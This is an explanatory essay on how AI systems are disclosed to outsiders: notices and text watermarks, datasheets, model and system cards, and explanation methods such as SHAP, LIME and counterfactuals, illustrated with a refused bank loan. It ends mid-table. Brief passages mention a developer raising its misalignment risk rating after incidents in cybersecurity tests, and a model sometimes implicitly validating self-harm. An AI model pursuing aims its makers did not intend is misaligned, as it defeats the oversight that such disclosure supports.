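# Disclosure methods for AI systems and the expertise needed to use them

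## What disclosure is and what has to happen for it to work

Disclosure means making information about an AI system available to someone outside the team that built it. For example, a company may post a notice that a chatbot is a machine, publish a report on how it tested a model, give a reason for a single decision, or let an outside expert examine the model's internals. Disclosure applies both to older systems that score and rank people, such as those banks use to judge borrowers, and to language models, which write text in answer to a request. The idea dates from the 1970s and the rise of automated consumer credit scoring.

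By the late 2010s, most organisations that wrote principles for AI had endorsed some form of transparency. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethics guidelines from companies, governments, universities and others, and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. The guidelines agreed less than this count suggests, because it groups "explainability", "interpretability", "communication" and "disclosure" under one heading. They also differed widely on what an organisation should reveal, such as source code, its use of data, a system's limitations or even its investments in AI. Private companies mostly proposed technical solutions, while calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit groups. Only a few documents linked transparency to dialogue or public participation. The rest seem to treat it as something an organisation hands over,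 with little attention to the people who receive it.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, relying on a score from a model it bought from a vendor. The vendor is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains a model. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. The loan officer who reads the score is a user. The applicant is an affected person, because the bank used the system to decide about her. She doesn't use it herself and may not know it exists.

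Some of the literature treats these last two as one group. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) defines developer, deployer and user, then gives credit approval as an example where a "user" wants to know the reason for a decision. It is better to keep the two separate, because the officer can query the system while the applicant gets a letter.

Other people also have an interest in the refusal. A regulator supervises the bank and can demand records from it. An assessor is an outside expert or organisation that tests a system or checks a developer's claims about it. The general public includes future applicants and journalists who might report on the refusal.

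These parties want different things. Weller lists eight purposes that transparency can serve, including helping a developer find faults, letting a person check and challenge a decision, and allowing an expert to trace a decision step by step after something has gone wrong. In two of the eight, the explanation benefits the deployer rather than its audience. The deployer may explain a decision so that people feel comfortable and keep using the product, or so that they buy something. Weller illustrates the danger with a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they gave a real one (they were in a rush), and 93% when they gave an empty one (they had to make copies). A bank that writes "we refused your application because of your credit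 assessment" is also giving an empty reason, and the applicant may well accept it.

### Four methods and the words for them

The applicant, the officer, the regulator and the assessor will ask different questions about the refusal, and different methods answer them.

| Method | What it is | Question it answers | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Written information about how a developer built and tested a system, and about its limits | What is this system, and what is it fit for? | The vendor's description of its data, its tests and the intended borrowers |
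| Explanation | An account of why a system gave a particular output, made for a person to read | Why this result? | The reasons in the refusal letter |
| Interpretability | The study of what goes on inside a model, from its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity | How does the model work? | An engineer's study of how the model combines income with past debts |
| Audit | A structured check against stated claims or criteria, by someone who did not build the system | Does the system do what its makers claim? | An assessor's test of whether men and women with like finances get like scores |

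Transparency here means that the people who receive a disclosure can understand it and act on it. It is a possible result of these methods rather than one of them, so a bank can disclose a great deal without achieving any transparency.

Other authors define these terms differently, which will confuse a reader who moves between them. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* concedes that the field has no broadly agreed definitions. He uses "interpretability" both for how a model works and for why it gave one output, which the table above separates. He reserves "transparency" for how people designed, tested and govern a system, which is closer to documentation. He also points out that "explanation" is ambiguous, because philosophers of science usually mean a statement of what caused something, while many computer scientists mean a second, simpler model that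 imitates the complicated one. Such a model might help an engineer work out why the bank refused the applicant, but it is a tool for arriving at an explanation, not something the bank could put in her letter.

This confusion causes practical problems. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sets out seven definitions of transparency from different fields and argues that policymakers and engineers often talk past each other as a result. A legislator who demands transparency from the bank may want a plain statement of what data it holds on borrowers. A researcher may take the same demand to mean enough technical detail to reproduce the vendor's results. They could then disagree about whether the bank had complied, even if they agreed on the facts.

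### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reached its result. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) builds on her account, which remains useful because each source of opacity needs a different remedy.

One source is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The vendor guards its scoring formula from competitors and may also fear that borrowers who knew the formula would game it. The remedy is legal, and someone has to decide who may see what and under what duty of confidence. Larsson and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between the public's need to supervise AI systems and the need to protect security and fair competition.

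Lack of technical skill is another obstacle. If the vendor gave the applicant its code, she would probably learn nothing from it without training or somebody to read it for her. Larsson and colleagues are wary of relying on training alone, because it can shift the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities to individuals, who must then educate themselves, keep up with the technology and take action on their own.

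The last source is complexity that even experts can't fully understand. Burrell describes a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people interpret meaning. Mittelstadt writes that a trained model can consist of millions of features (the pieces of information it weighs) whose behaviours depend on one another. Even the vendor's engineers may be unable to say why this applicant fell below the line. The remedies are technical, since neither a court order nor a training course will fix the problem. They include using a simpler model, building tools that give an approximate account of the complicated one, and testing how it behaves from outside. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for the simple model whenever the stakes are high.

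It is easy to apply the wrong remedy. Weller mentions a Bulgarian law that requires much government software to be open source, on the grounds that taxpayers paid for it and should be able to see it. The law addresses secrecy about code, but a machine learning system consists of both algorithms and data, and Weller notes that access to only one of them may reveal little. Open code also does not help citizens who cannot program.

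### The steps a disclosure must pass

Governments were using disclosure to regulate food, pollution and finance long before the present interest in AI, and there is a fair amount of evidence on how it went. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil study what they call targeted transparency, in which a government compels companies or agencies to publish standardised facts to reduce a particular risk or improve a service. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes a demanding "action cycle" in which an organisation provides information, people use it, and the organisation responds to what they do. For an AI system, the cycle has five steps.

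1. Someone produces the information. In the loan case the bank and the vendor must keep records while the system runs, because without the right data nobody can reconstruct a decision afterwards.
2. The information reaches a person who could use it. A technical report on the vendor's website does not reach an applicant who has never heard of the vendor.
3. That person understands it.
4. That person acts on it. The applicant might correct an error in her credit file, apply elsewhere or complain.
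5. The developer or deployer responds. The bank changes its practice, or presses the vendor to repair the model.

A disclosure can fail at any step. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere and concluded that the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

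Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County show the cycle working. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C in the front window, based on an inspector's score on a 100-point hygiene checklist. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *From Food to Finance*, report research suggesting that hygiene improved and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Customers see the grade as they decide whether to go in, can read it in a second, and can walk to the next restaurant if they dislike it. The refused borrower is in a much weaker position because she learns of the score after the decision, she did not choose the model, and the next bank may have bought the same one.

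People can also understand a disclosure and act on it in ways the policymaker did not want. Nutrition labels in the United States were supposed to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, and Fung and colleagues observe that people who just cut calories often did little about saturated fat, the more serious risk. Organisations can respond badly too. Weil and colleagues warn that hospitals that have to disclose only some aspects of patient safety may let the unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients from coming. A bank that had to publish only its approval rate could presumably raise it by discouraging weak applicants.

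The steps do not always run in order, and the reader need not be the affected person. Some chemical companies began cutting toxic pollution when they learned they would have to disclose it, before the public or the press had reacted. Few small investors read company accounts closely, but brokers, analysts and fund managers do, and companies watch the resulting share price. Weil and colleagues give such third parties a large role but caution that their agendas may differ from those of the people they claim to represent. A consumer group that can read the vendor's documentation may therefore help the loan applicant more than a clearer letter would.

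The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, proposed a similar standard for scientific data in its 2012 report *Science as an Open Enterprise*. It called for "intelligent openness", meaning that information should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. Three of those conditions correspond closely to the steps of reaching, understanding and acting. The other, "assessable", adds that readers must be able to judge whether the information is true. If the vendor states that its model treats men and women alike, the applicant can find and understand the sentence but still has no way to judge whether it is true. To pass the third step, a disclosure therefore needs to include, or point to, the evidence that would let a reader or an assessor check it.

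### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that calls for transparency assume that observing a system yields knowledge of it, and that this knowledge gives the power to govern it. They list ten ways in which these assumptions fail. An organisation may be indifferent to exposure, in which case disclosure has no effect. It may release so many records that the important ones are hard to find. Even experts with full access may not understand a system. When Google's photo application labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had access to the entire design but could not say precisely where the problem lay. And if a system keeps changing, an inspection of it is out of date as soon as it is finished.

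The list rests on Ananny and Crawford's view that an algorithmic system is an arrangement of people, institutions, data and code, and that overseeing it requires looking across the arrangement rather than inside any single part. In the loan case, the score has no effect until the bank sets a cut-off and tells its officers whether they may overrule it, so someone could understand the vendor's model perfectly and still miss the decision that caused the harm.

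Much of this seems right, and the two authors allow that access to code may be necessary for accountability, though they deny that it is sufficient. The natural reply is that disclosure was only ever one input to accountability, as in American mortgage lending. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires banks to publish data on their lending by race, gender, income level and census tract. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, as Fung and colleagues describe it, regulators may weigh that information when a bank asks permission to merge with or acquire another. Refused borrowers don't have to read the data themselves, because the regulator examines the pattern of lending, wherever in the bank it arises, and the bank needs the regulator's permission.

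The reply depends on such a regulator existing and on the subject being measurable. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other tools when there are no agreed measures, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when agencies lack the capacity to run the scheme. Lending does fairly well on measurement, since a loan model makes one kind of decision and a regulator can tally the results by group. A regulator has no comparable way to tally the results of a language model that answers whatever people ask it.

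## Notices, labels and written documentation

For language models, lawmakers have mostly asked developers and deployers for written information, ranging from one line in a chat window to reports of more than 200 pages. The longer forms are harder to write and to read.

### Notices and marks on generated content

The least demanding disclosure is a notice that a person is dealing with a machine. The deployer writes a sentence and decides where to show it, and the reader only has to know the language. But the reader learns very little from it. A bank customer who reads "you are chatting with an AI assistant" doesn't learn how often the assistant is wrong or whether anyone at the bank checks its answers.

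In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required such notices since 2 August 2026. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, a summary by Luxembourg's industry federation, explains that people must be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Some duties fall on "providers", the Act's word for developers, and others on deployers. According to *You Talkin' to Me?*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the duties also cover synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that read emotions or sort people by bodily features. Usercentrics, which sells consent software, notes one of the exceptions, for AI-assisted content that a human editor reviews before publication.

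The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028. It did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses in its title. The one concession is extra time to add machine-readable marks. According to ComplianceHub, generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to start marking their output, while newer systems must do so from their first day. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to FEDIL, nobody has to label content published before the duties began.

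Machine-readable marks take substantial engineering. A developer can attach a signed record of origin to a file, but a screenshot won't preserve it. The developer can instead hide a signal in the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this for text. Before the model picks each word, the software uses the preceding word and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and nudges the model towards green words. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary passage of 200 words should contain about 50 green words, give or take 6, so a passage with 90 almost certainly carries the mark.

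A reader cannot see the watermark in a passage of text and needs a detector to find it. She also needs to know that a negative result proves little, since the text may have come from a model that doesn't add a watermark, or someone may have paraphrased it.

### What labels do to trust and belief

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI than in those who did not. Changing the wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The effect was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate. The loss of trust was greater when a third party exposed the use of AI.

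Experiments show that disclosing the use of AI lowers trust, which gives an honest firm a reason to keep quiet if it thinks nobody will find out. A compulsory label removes some of the temptation because competitors lose trust too, but only if somebody can detect the firms that leave it off. The loss of trust isn't clearly a bad result. If a professor grades essays with a tool that grades badly, students ought to trust the grades less. The experiments don't show that trust falls further than it should.

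Labels seem to have much less effect on belief. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

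The label described an *expert* model, which may have lent the message some authority. A label on a faked photograph could also work differently, because the viewer learns from it that the event may never have happened, whereas an argument can be good whoever wrote it. Still, the participants noticed and understood the label but responded no differently. Labels are probably not a reliable way for lawmakers to protect voters from machine-written persuasion.

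### Datasheets and the summary of training content

A datasheet documents the data behind a model, whereas a label covers a single output. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing how they behave. The dataset's makers answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and should not use it for, and who maintains it.

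Much of this has to be written down during the work, because staff leave and nobody remembers why certain records were dropped. Reading a datasheet also takes some statistical training. Suppose the vendor of the loan model writes that its data covers "all loans issued between 2015 and 2022". A statistician would notice, as a lay reader might not, that the data contains only people whom banks accepted, so the model had no data on how refused applicants would have repaid.

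Developers of large language models publish much less than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with a few sentences on filtering and the company's web crawler. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* is about as brief, listing public information and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. Neither description would let an outsider judge whether the data suits a particular purpose.

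The AI Act requires a little more disclosure. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market have had to publish a summary of the content they trained on. ComplianceHub notes that models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, and that the Omnibus did not change these dates. The European Commission's template requires companies to list the main datasets and, for material scraped from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a lighter duty for small companies. A newspaper can use this list to check whether a developer scraped its site heavily, but not to find out which articles the developer took or what the model learned from them. The summary is therefore more useful to copyright holders than to a bank that wants to know whether the model is suitable for its customers.

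### Model cards and what developers leave blank

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and sets out its intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, the data they tested it on, and its performance for different groups of people. A card for the loan model might give error rates for women under thirty as well as for borrowers overall. To calculate the rate for young women, the vendor needs test data that records sex and age and includes enough of them for a reliable estimate. The reader needs to know that "error" covers both refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who won't.

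*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of what developers write in model cards. It examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as it stood in October 2022. Fewer than half of the 74,970 models had a card, but the 32,111 that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained.

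| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. The gap was widening, because the share of cards with a training section was growing while the shares for most other sections were falling. Even the environmental figure overstates how much developers wrote, because software had filled in about 85% of those sections automatically. Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card to break down test results by group, but developers who reported results tended to give one overall score, which can hide poor performance for a particular group.

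Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a card affects how often a model is downloaded. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team measured the change in weekly downloads between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, then subtracted the change for 92 similar models that got no new card, to remove any general rise or fall in traffic. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately by comparison. This suggests that cards reach people and influence what they choose, but download counts don't show whether those people understood the cards or used the models more carefully afterwards. A good card could also reduce downloads by warning off people for whom the model is unsuitable, and that would look like a failure by this measure.

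More recently, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. About 60% named out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% discussed interpretability. The evaluation figure is weak evidence of improvement since 2022, when 15% of cards had an evaluation section, because the later sample is much smaller and the two teams defined their categories differently. Both studies found that developers document the technical build most fully, which is the information an engineer needs to run the model.

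### System cards and the laws behind them

A system card is a report that a developer publishes on a released AI system, describing its tests, limits and safeguards. It covers more than the model because a company may use the same model with different filters and instructions in different products. To write one, the developer must run hundreds of tests, keep the results and decide which to publish.

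California now requires part of this by law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes two kinds of publication:

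- A frontier AI framework explains how the company as a whole identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects the weights of unreleased models and governs its own internal use of them.
- A transparency report covers a particular model and summarises its capabilities, its intended uses, the results of risk assessments, evaluations by third parties, and safeguards.

SB 53 places its heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)* records the same threshold. A company may publish its transparency report as part of a system card, so a previously voluntary practice is now a way to comply with the law. Developers still have considerable freedom to choose which tests to run and how to present them. The law also focuses on catastrophic risks,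 so a developer could comply without telling a bank anything about how its model treats borrowers.

System cards have grown long. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has 212 pages. The June card for their predecessors had 319, and a LessWrong reviewer who regularly reads these documents admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. Length doesn't guarantee completeness. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Google's brief card for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages, and complained that both companies mentioned tests without giving the results. Others have started to digest the cards for a wider audience. *Model Cards*, by a group called Free Systems, turns them into trading cards and invites visitors to compare models and look for gaps in what the companies report.

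### Reading one result

One result from the September card shows how much a reader has to supply. It concerns conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic has policy experts describe an imaginary user, with aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays that user over several turns. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout, by the standard of a rubric for this subject. These are the shares that passed:

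| Model | On claude.ai | Through the API, with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94% (± 7%) | 60% (± 14%) |
| Opus 5 | 90% (± 9%) | 69% (± 9%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 90% (± 6%) | 63% (± 10%) |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 58% (± 14%) |
| Mythos 5 | Not available there | 54% (± 14%) |

Readers need some knowledge to understand even the column headings. Other companies use the API to build the model into their own products. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a deployer places ahead of every conversation. Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, has one that includes safety instructions.

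Working out which model Anthropic tested takes some care. Anthropic released one set of weights in two configurations, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted customers. The table lists the 60% under Fable 5.1, but the same figure appears in the text beneath it as a result for Mythos 5.1. The discrepancy probably matters little here, because the safeguards that differ concern other subjects, but only a reader who remembers the introduction would know that.

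The table and its caption omit the number of conversations and the meaning of "±", but a reader who knows some statistics can estimate the number. If the figure after "±" marks a 95% confidence interval for a simple proportion, there were about 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 ÷ 0.14)², or 47, conversations. If it marks one standard error, there were only about 12. Either way the sample is small, and several conversations based on the same imaginary user would resemble one another, so they would provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

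Fable 5.1 scored six points higher than Mythos 5, but each score has a margin of error of 14 points, so the margin on the difference is about 20. The new model may be better, worse or the same, and Anthropic reasonably calls the two "comparable". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is similarly careful, describing a slightly lower result on election integrity as within the margin of error. The jump from 60% to 94% between the two columns, however, is far too large to put down to chance, and it suggests that the system prompt has a large effect on the score.

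A lay reader could overestimate or underestimate the risk here. One poor turn can fail a whole conversation, so she would be wrong to think that 40% of the model's answers are dangerous. On single messages that posed a potential risk, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 99.3% of the time. Anthropic's reviewers did find that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, though within responses that discouraged it and pointed the user towards human help. Someone in distress who uses another company's app may get a model without those instructions, so the reader would also be wrong to assume that the 94% applies wherever she meets the model. Anthropic urges such companies to add comparable safeguards and reports that the further protections it applies to the API in production also help, but the table has no figure for the API with those protections.

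She may well see neither number. The executive summary mentions only that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations and that it handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai system prompt.

Documentation of this kind seems to suit the people who build AI systems better than the people who use them. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Among the builders, 53% said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of users. The team recruited partly through an online panel and partly through acquaintances, so the exact percentages may not hold for the wider population, but the gap between builders and users is wide. The gap does not simply reflect users wanting something else, because all three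 groups had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve.

### Documents about a changing system

Smith and colleagues also repeat a common criticism of written documentation, that it describes a system at one moment while the system keeps changing. Ananny and Crawford made much the same point about inspection in general. However, developers can revise the document and log what they changed, and some do.

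Most entries in these logs correct the document while the system stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic later explained that it had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets, though the reported scores came from other puzzles. A day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model and corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. It revised the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 three times in one month. One revision narrowed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models" to match the wording of an earlier card, a change readers would have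 had little chance of noticing without the log.

A system can change after its documentation is published. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic altered a safeguard that governs use of the model for developing frontier language models, and rewrote the relevant passages of the model's *System Card* (2026). The card's log records the change, as intended. But Anthropic also deleted a footnote about models with the earlier safeguard because it was no longer relevant. Anyone trying to establish what the model's first users had dealt with would still need that information, and would have to find a copy of the original card.

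Outsiders can keep copies of companies' documents and check them for changes. ConductAtlas, a service that does this, detected an edit to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card on 2 September 2026. Its *Change record* (2026) reports that only links to other pages had changed, which saves other readers from comparing the versions themselves. Readers may also need to combine several documents, because OpenAI documents some new models as updates. The GPT-5.2 card describes the company's approach to safety as largely the same as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, so a full account requires reading all three.

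Change logs work less well for parts of the system that a company can alter without releasing a new model. The 94% in the self-harm test depends on claude.ai's system prompt, and Anthropic rewrote part of that prompt shortly before launch. It could do so again any day, and the figure would then be out of date. Deployers also write their own system prompts, which the developer's card doesn't cover. New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the 212-page card.

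A system card can go out of date even if the system does not change. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. In August it raised the rating to "low" in one of its periodic risk reports, which cover all its current models together, because of incidents that had come to light in cybersecurity tests. Opus 5 had not changed, but Anthropic had become less sure of its judgement, and someone relying only on the July card would not have known.

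## Explaining a single decision

A model card describes a model as a whole, so it cannot show the refused borrower why she in particular fell short. For that the bank needs an explanation of her own score. Three methods are common for models that score and rank people. Shapley values divide the score among the inputs, a local surrogate imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case, and a counterfactual is a change that would have led to a different decision. (Language models can also write out reasons for their own answers, and some systems explain themselves in conversation, both of which raise separate problems.)

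A simplified loan model with two inputs, income and debts, is enough to compare the methods. The bank lends to anyone who scores 38 or more. The applicant has a low income and heavy debts, and the bank compares her with an imaginary borrower who has ordinary income and debts.

| Income | Debts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 50 | Loan |
| The applicant's | Ordinary | 40 | Loan |
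| Ordinary | The applicant's | 35 | Refusal |
| The applicant's | The applicant's | 15 | Refusal |

### Dividing the score among the inputs

The applicant scored 35 points below the ordinary borrower, and she may want to know how many of those points she lost through her income. The answer depends on the order in which the bank replaces the ordinary borrower's details with hers. If it changes the income first, the score drops from 50 to 40, a loss of 10. If it changes the debts first, her income then takes the score from 35 to 15, a loss of 20. The order matters because the model adds an extra penalty for having both problems at once.

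In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among players whose contributions depend on one another. He averaged each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a method based on this idea. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each input as a player and the prediction as the payout. The applicant's income lowers her score by 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −15. Her debts lower it by 15 points if they come first and 25 if they come second, so their value is −20. Together the two values account for the whole gap of 35 points.

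For a model with n inputs, the value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is any set of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline values, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in score when input i is added to S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The sum covers every S, including the empty set. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, which gives the averages above.

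Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that assign each input a number and sum the numbers, only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable. The values add up to the actual prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input counts for more.

The calculation is difficult because it takes so much computing. Each combination of inputs needs its own score, and n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Two inputs need four scores, as in the table, but 20 need about a million and 30 need more than a billion. The baseline is usually a sample of past borrowers rather than one imaginary person, so the software must also average over the whole sample for each combination. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, which in practice means nobody knows a method that stays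 fast for every kind of model as the number of inputs grows.

Analysts therefore estimate the values. A simple way is to try a random selection of orders. With 20 inputs, 500 orders require about 10,000 scores instead of a million, though the results vary slightly between runs. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general method, scores a sample of combinations and fits a regression to them, with weights that make the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. It assumes that the inputs are independent, so it may combine the applicant's small income with another borrower's enormous mortgage and have the model score a combination that no real person could have. Tree SHAP is a faster version for models made of decision trees. It follows the branches, which avoids scoring most of the combinations but requires access to the model itself.

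Whoever runs SHAP must also choose the baseline, and that choice can completely change the explanation. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who has the same low income but ordinary debts and who scored 40. The gap is now 25 points, and SHAP attributes all of it to debts and none to income, because the two incomes are the same. Both explanations are correct, but only the first shows that the bank lowers scores for low income.

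### Imitating the model near one case

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in a 2016 paper. It is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in a small region, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. The procedure has five steps.

1. The software makes a large number of altered copies of the applicant's record, with somewhat different incomes and debts.
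2. It obtains the model's score for each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the applicant.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted scores. This is usually a linear regression, as *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) describes.
5. An analyst reads the coefficients of the simple model as the importance of each input for this applicant.

The weights in step 3 strongly affect the result. Suppose the four borrowers in the table serve as the copies. If the software gives almost no weight to the ordinary borrower, who differs from the applicant in both respects, the regression fits the other three exactly. It then puts the effect of income at 20 points and the effect of debts at 25, which add up to 45, although the real gap is 35. If the software weights all four borrowers equally, the regression gives 15 and 20, which here happen to match the Shapley values.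 According to *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, a basic difference between the two methods is that LIME does not guarantee that the effects add up to the gap.

Both sets of weights are valid. The narrow one more accurately describes how the model's output responds to small changes in the applicant's data, and the wide one describes how the output changes between an ordinary borrower and the applicant. But an analyst who accepts the software's default settings may not know which description she has produced.

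LIME and SHAP also work on text, with words as the inputs. In *The Need for Standardized Explainability*, a model sorted a document into a miscellaneous category, and SHAP gave the highest value to the word "different". That word may well have influenced the model, but knowing this would not help many readers judge whether the category was sensible.

### Finding a change that would have reversed the decision

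In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that organisations give people counterfactuals, partly because these do not require anyone to look inside the model. To find a counterfactual, software starts from the applicant's record and searches for the nearest altered record that would be approved. Someone must first define "nearest", for instance by deciding how many euros of debt count as much as one euro of income, and must also rule out changes that no applicant can make, such as becoming ten years younger.

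In the example, changing only the applicant's debts to an ordinary level would have given her a score of 40, and she would have received the loan. Changing only her income to an ordinary level would have given her a score of 35, and the bank would still have refused her. The bank can therefore write, "You would have received this loan if your debts had been at an ordinary level."

She could not have worked this out from the Shapley values. She scored 15 and needed another 23 points, so values of 15 for income and 20 for debts suggest that neither change alone would have been enough. Ordinary debts would have been enough, because they would have raised her score by 25 points by also removing the extra penalty for having both problems. The Shapley value of 20 is the average of those 25 points and the 15 points that the same debts would take off the score of a borrower with an ordinary income.

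The Shapley calculation doesn't use the pass mark either. If the bank lent at 30, an ordinary income or ordinary debts alone would have secured the loan. If it lent at 45, she would have needed both. In each case the Shapley values would be −15 for income and −20 for debts. They show how the model got from 50 to 15, while the counterfactual shows what would have had to change for her to get the loan. An engineer who suspects a fault in the model probably needs the Shapley values. The applicant may prefer the counterfactual, but from that alone she would not learn that her income lowered her score nearly as much as her debts did.

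With more inputs, there are usually many counterfactuals for the same refusal. She might have passed with €8,000 less debt, two fewer credit cards, or a smaller loan. A considerate bank would tell her the change she could most easily make, but another might choose the one that drew least attention to an embarrassing part of its model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) is about this problem. Making the suggested change doesn't guarantee approval, either. The bank may have changed its model by the time she applies again, and if she pays off the debt from her savings, she may lose points for having less in the bank.

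### What the methods require

| | SHAP | LIME | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
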